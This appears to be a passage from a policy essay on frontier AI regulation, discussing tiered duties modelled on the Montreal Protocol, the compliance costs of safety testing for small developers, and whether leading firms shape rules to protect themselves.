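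One way to extend the rules is to give different duties to different companies. Every developer could have to register, report incidents and test for the best-known dangers, while only the leaders would have to look for new ones. Another is to start with a weak agreement and strengthen it. The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries signed in 1987, at first required only a 50% cut in the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members later agreed to eliminate them. They also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer countries to adapt. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

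Manufacturers covered by the Montreal Protocol could develop substitutes and sell those instead, but an AI developer that gives up a dangerous ability may have no equally profitable replacement. The protocol's trade restrictions and payments are still worth copying, because they made joining more attractive than staying out. Responsible Care had no incentives as strong, and the worst chemical companies could join without improving.

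### Would small developers pay more?

Safety work has fixed costs, so it takes a larger share of a small budget. If a proper set of tests cost $5 million a year, it would equal 0.1% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing, 2.3% of Z.ai's budget, 3.5% of MiniMax's and 25% of a start-up's $20 million budget. Several Chinese developers also told Graylin that the chip shortage left them with fewer resources for testing. They have an interest in saying so, but these figures support their claim.

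Exempting small companies works only when their models are harmless, because a cheap model that can help someone make a pathogen is as dangerous as an expensive one. Reducing the cost of compliance makes more sense. DNA suppliers can use free screening tools from non-profits such as SecureDNA, and AI developers can use free testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Governments could also run the most expensive tests themselves, particularly those that need classified knowledge about weapons.

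### Do the rules protect the companies that help write them?

Leading developers have a lot of influence over the proposals. ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for American federal law. Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's appeared on 2 June 2026, a day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Zuckerberg drafted the accord that Meta and its competitors later signed. A company that can easily afford to comply with a safety rule may support it because smaller rivals can't.

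This is a good reason to examine who would bear the cost, but it doesn't show that a rule is bad. OpenAI could afford either a $5 million licence fee for every developer or a $5 million testing requirement for companies that spend more than $1 billion, but only the licence fee would keep start-ups out. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for a high spending trigger on these grounds, and expect it to reduce pressure towards a more concentrated industry. Restrictions on open weights deserve more suspicion, because closed developers would lose little from them, while some of their strongest competitors would lose their main way of reaching customers.

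Incumbents may also use their influence to keep the rules weak. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their safety promises, and that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. If that is right, the leaders' blueprints are a greater threat to the public than to new companies.

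Gene synthesis shows that a rule can serve both companies' self-interest and safety. Some large DNA suppliers want governments to make screening compulsory, which would raise costs for competitors that don't screen. But those competitors would only have to start paying for checks that consortium members already carry out, and dangerous customers would have fewer suppliers to buy from.
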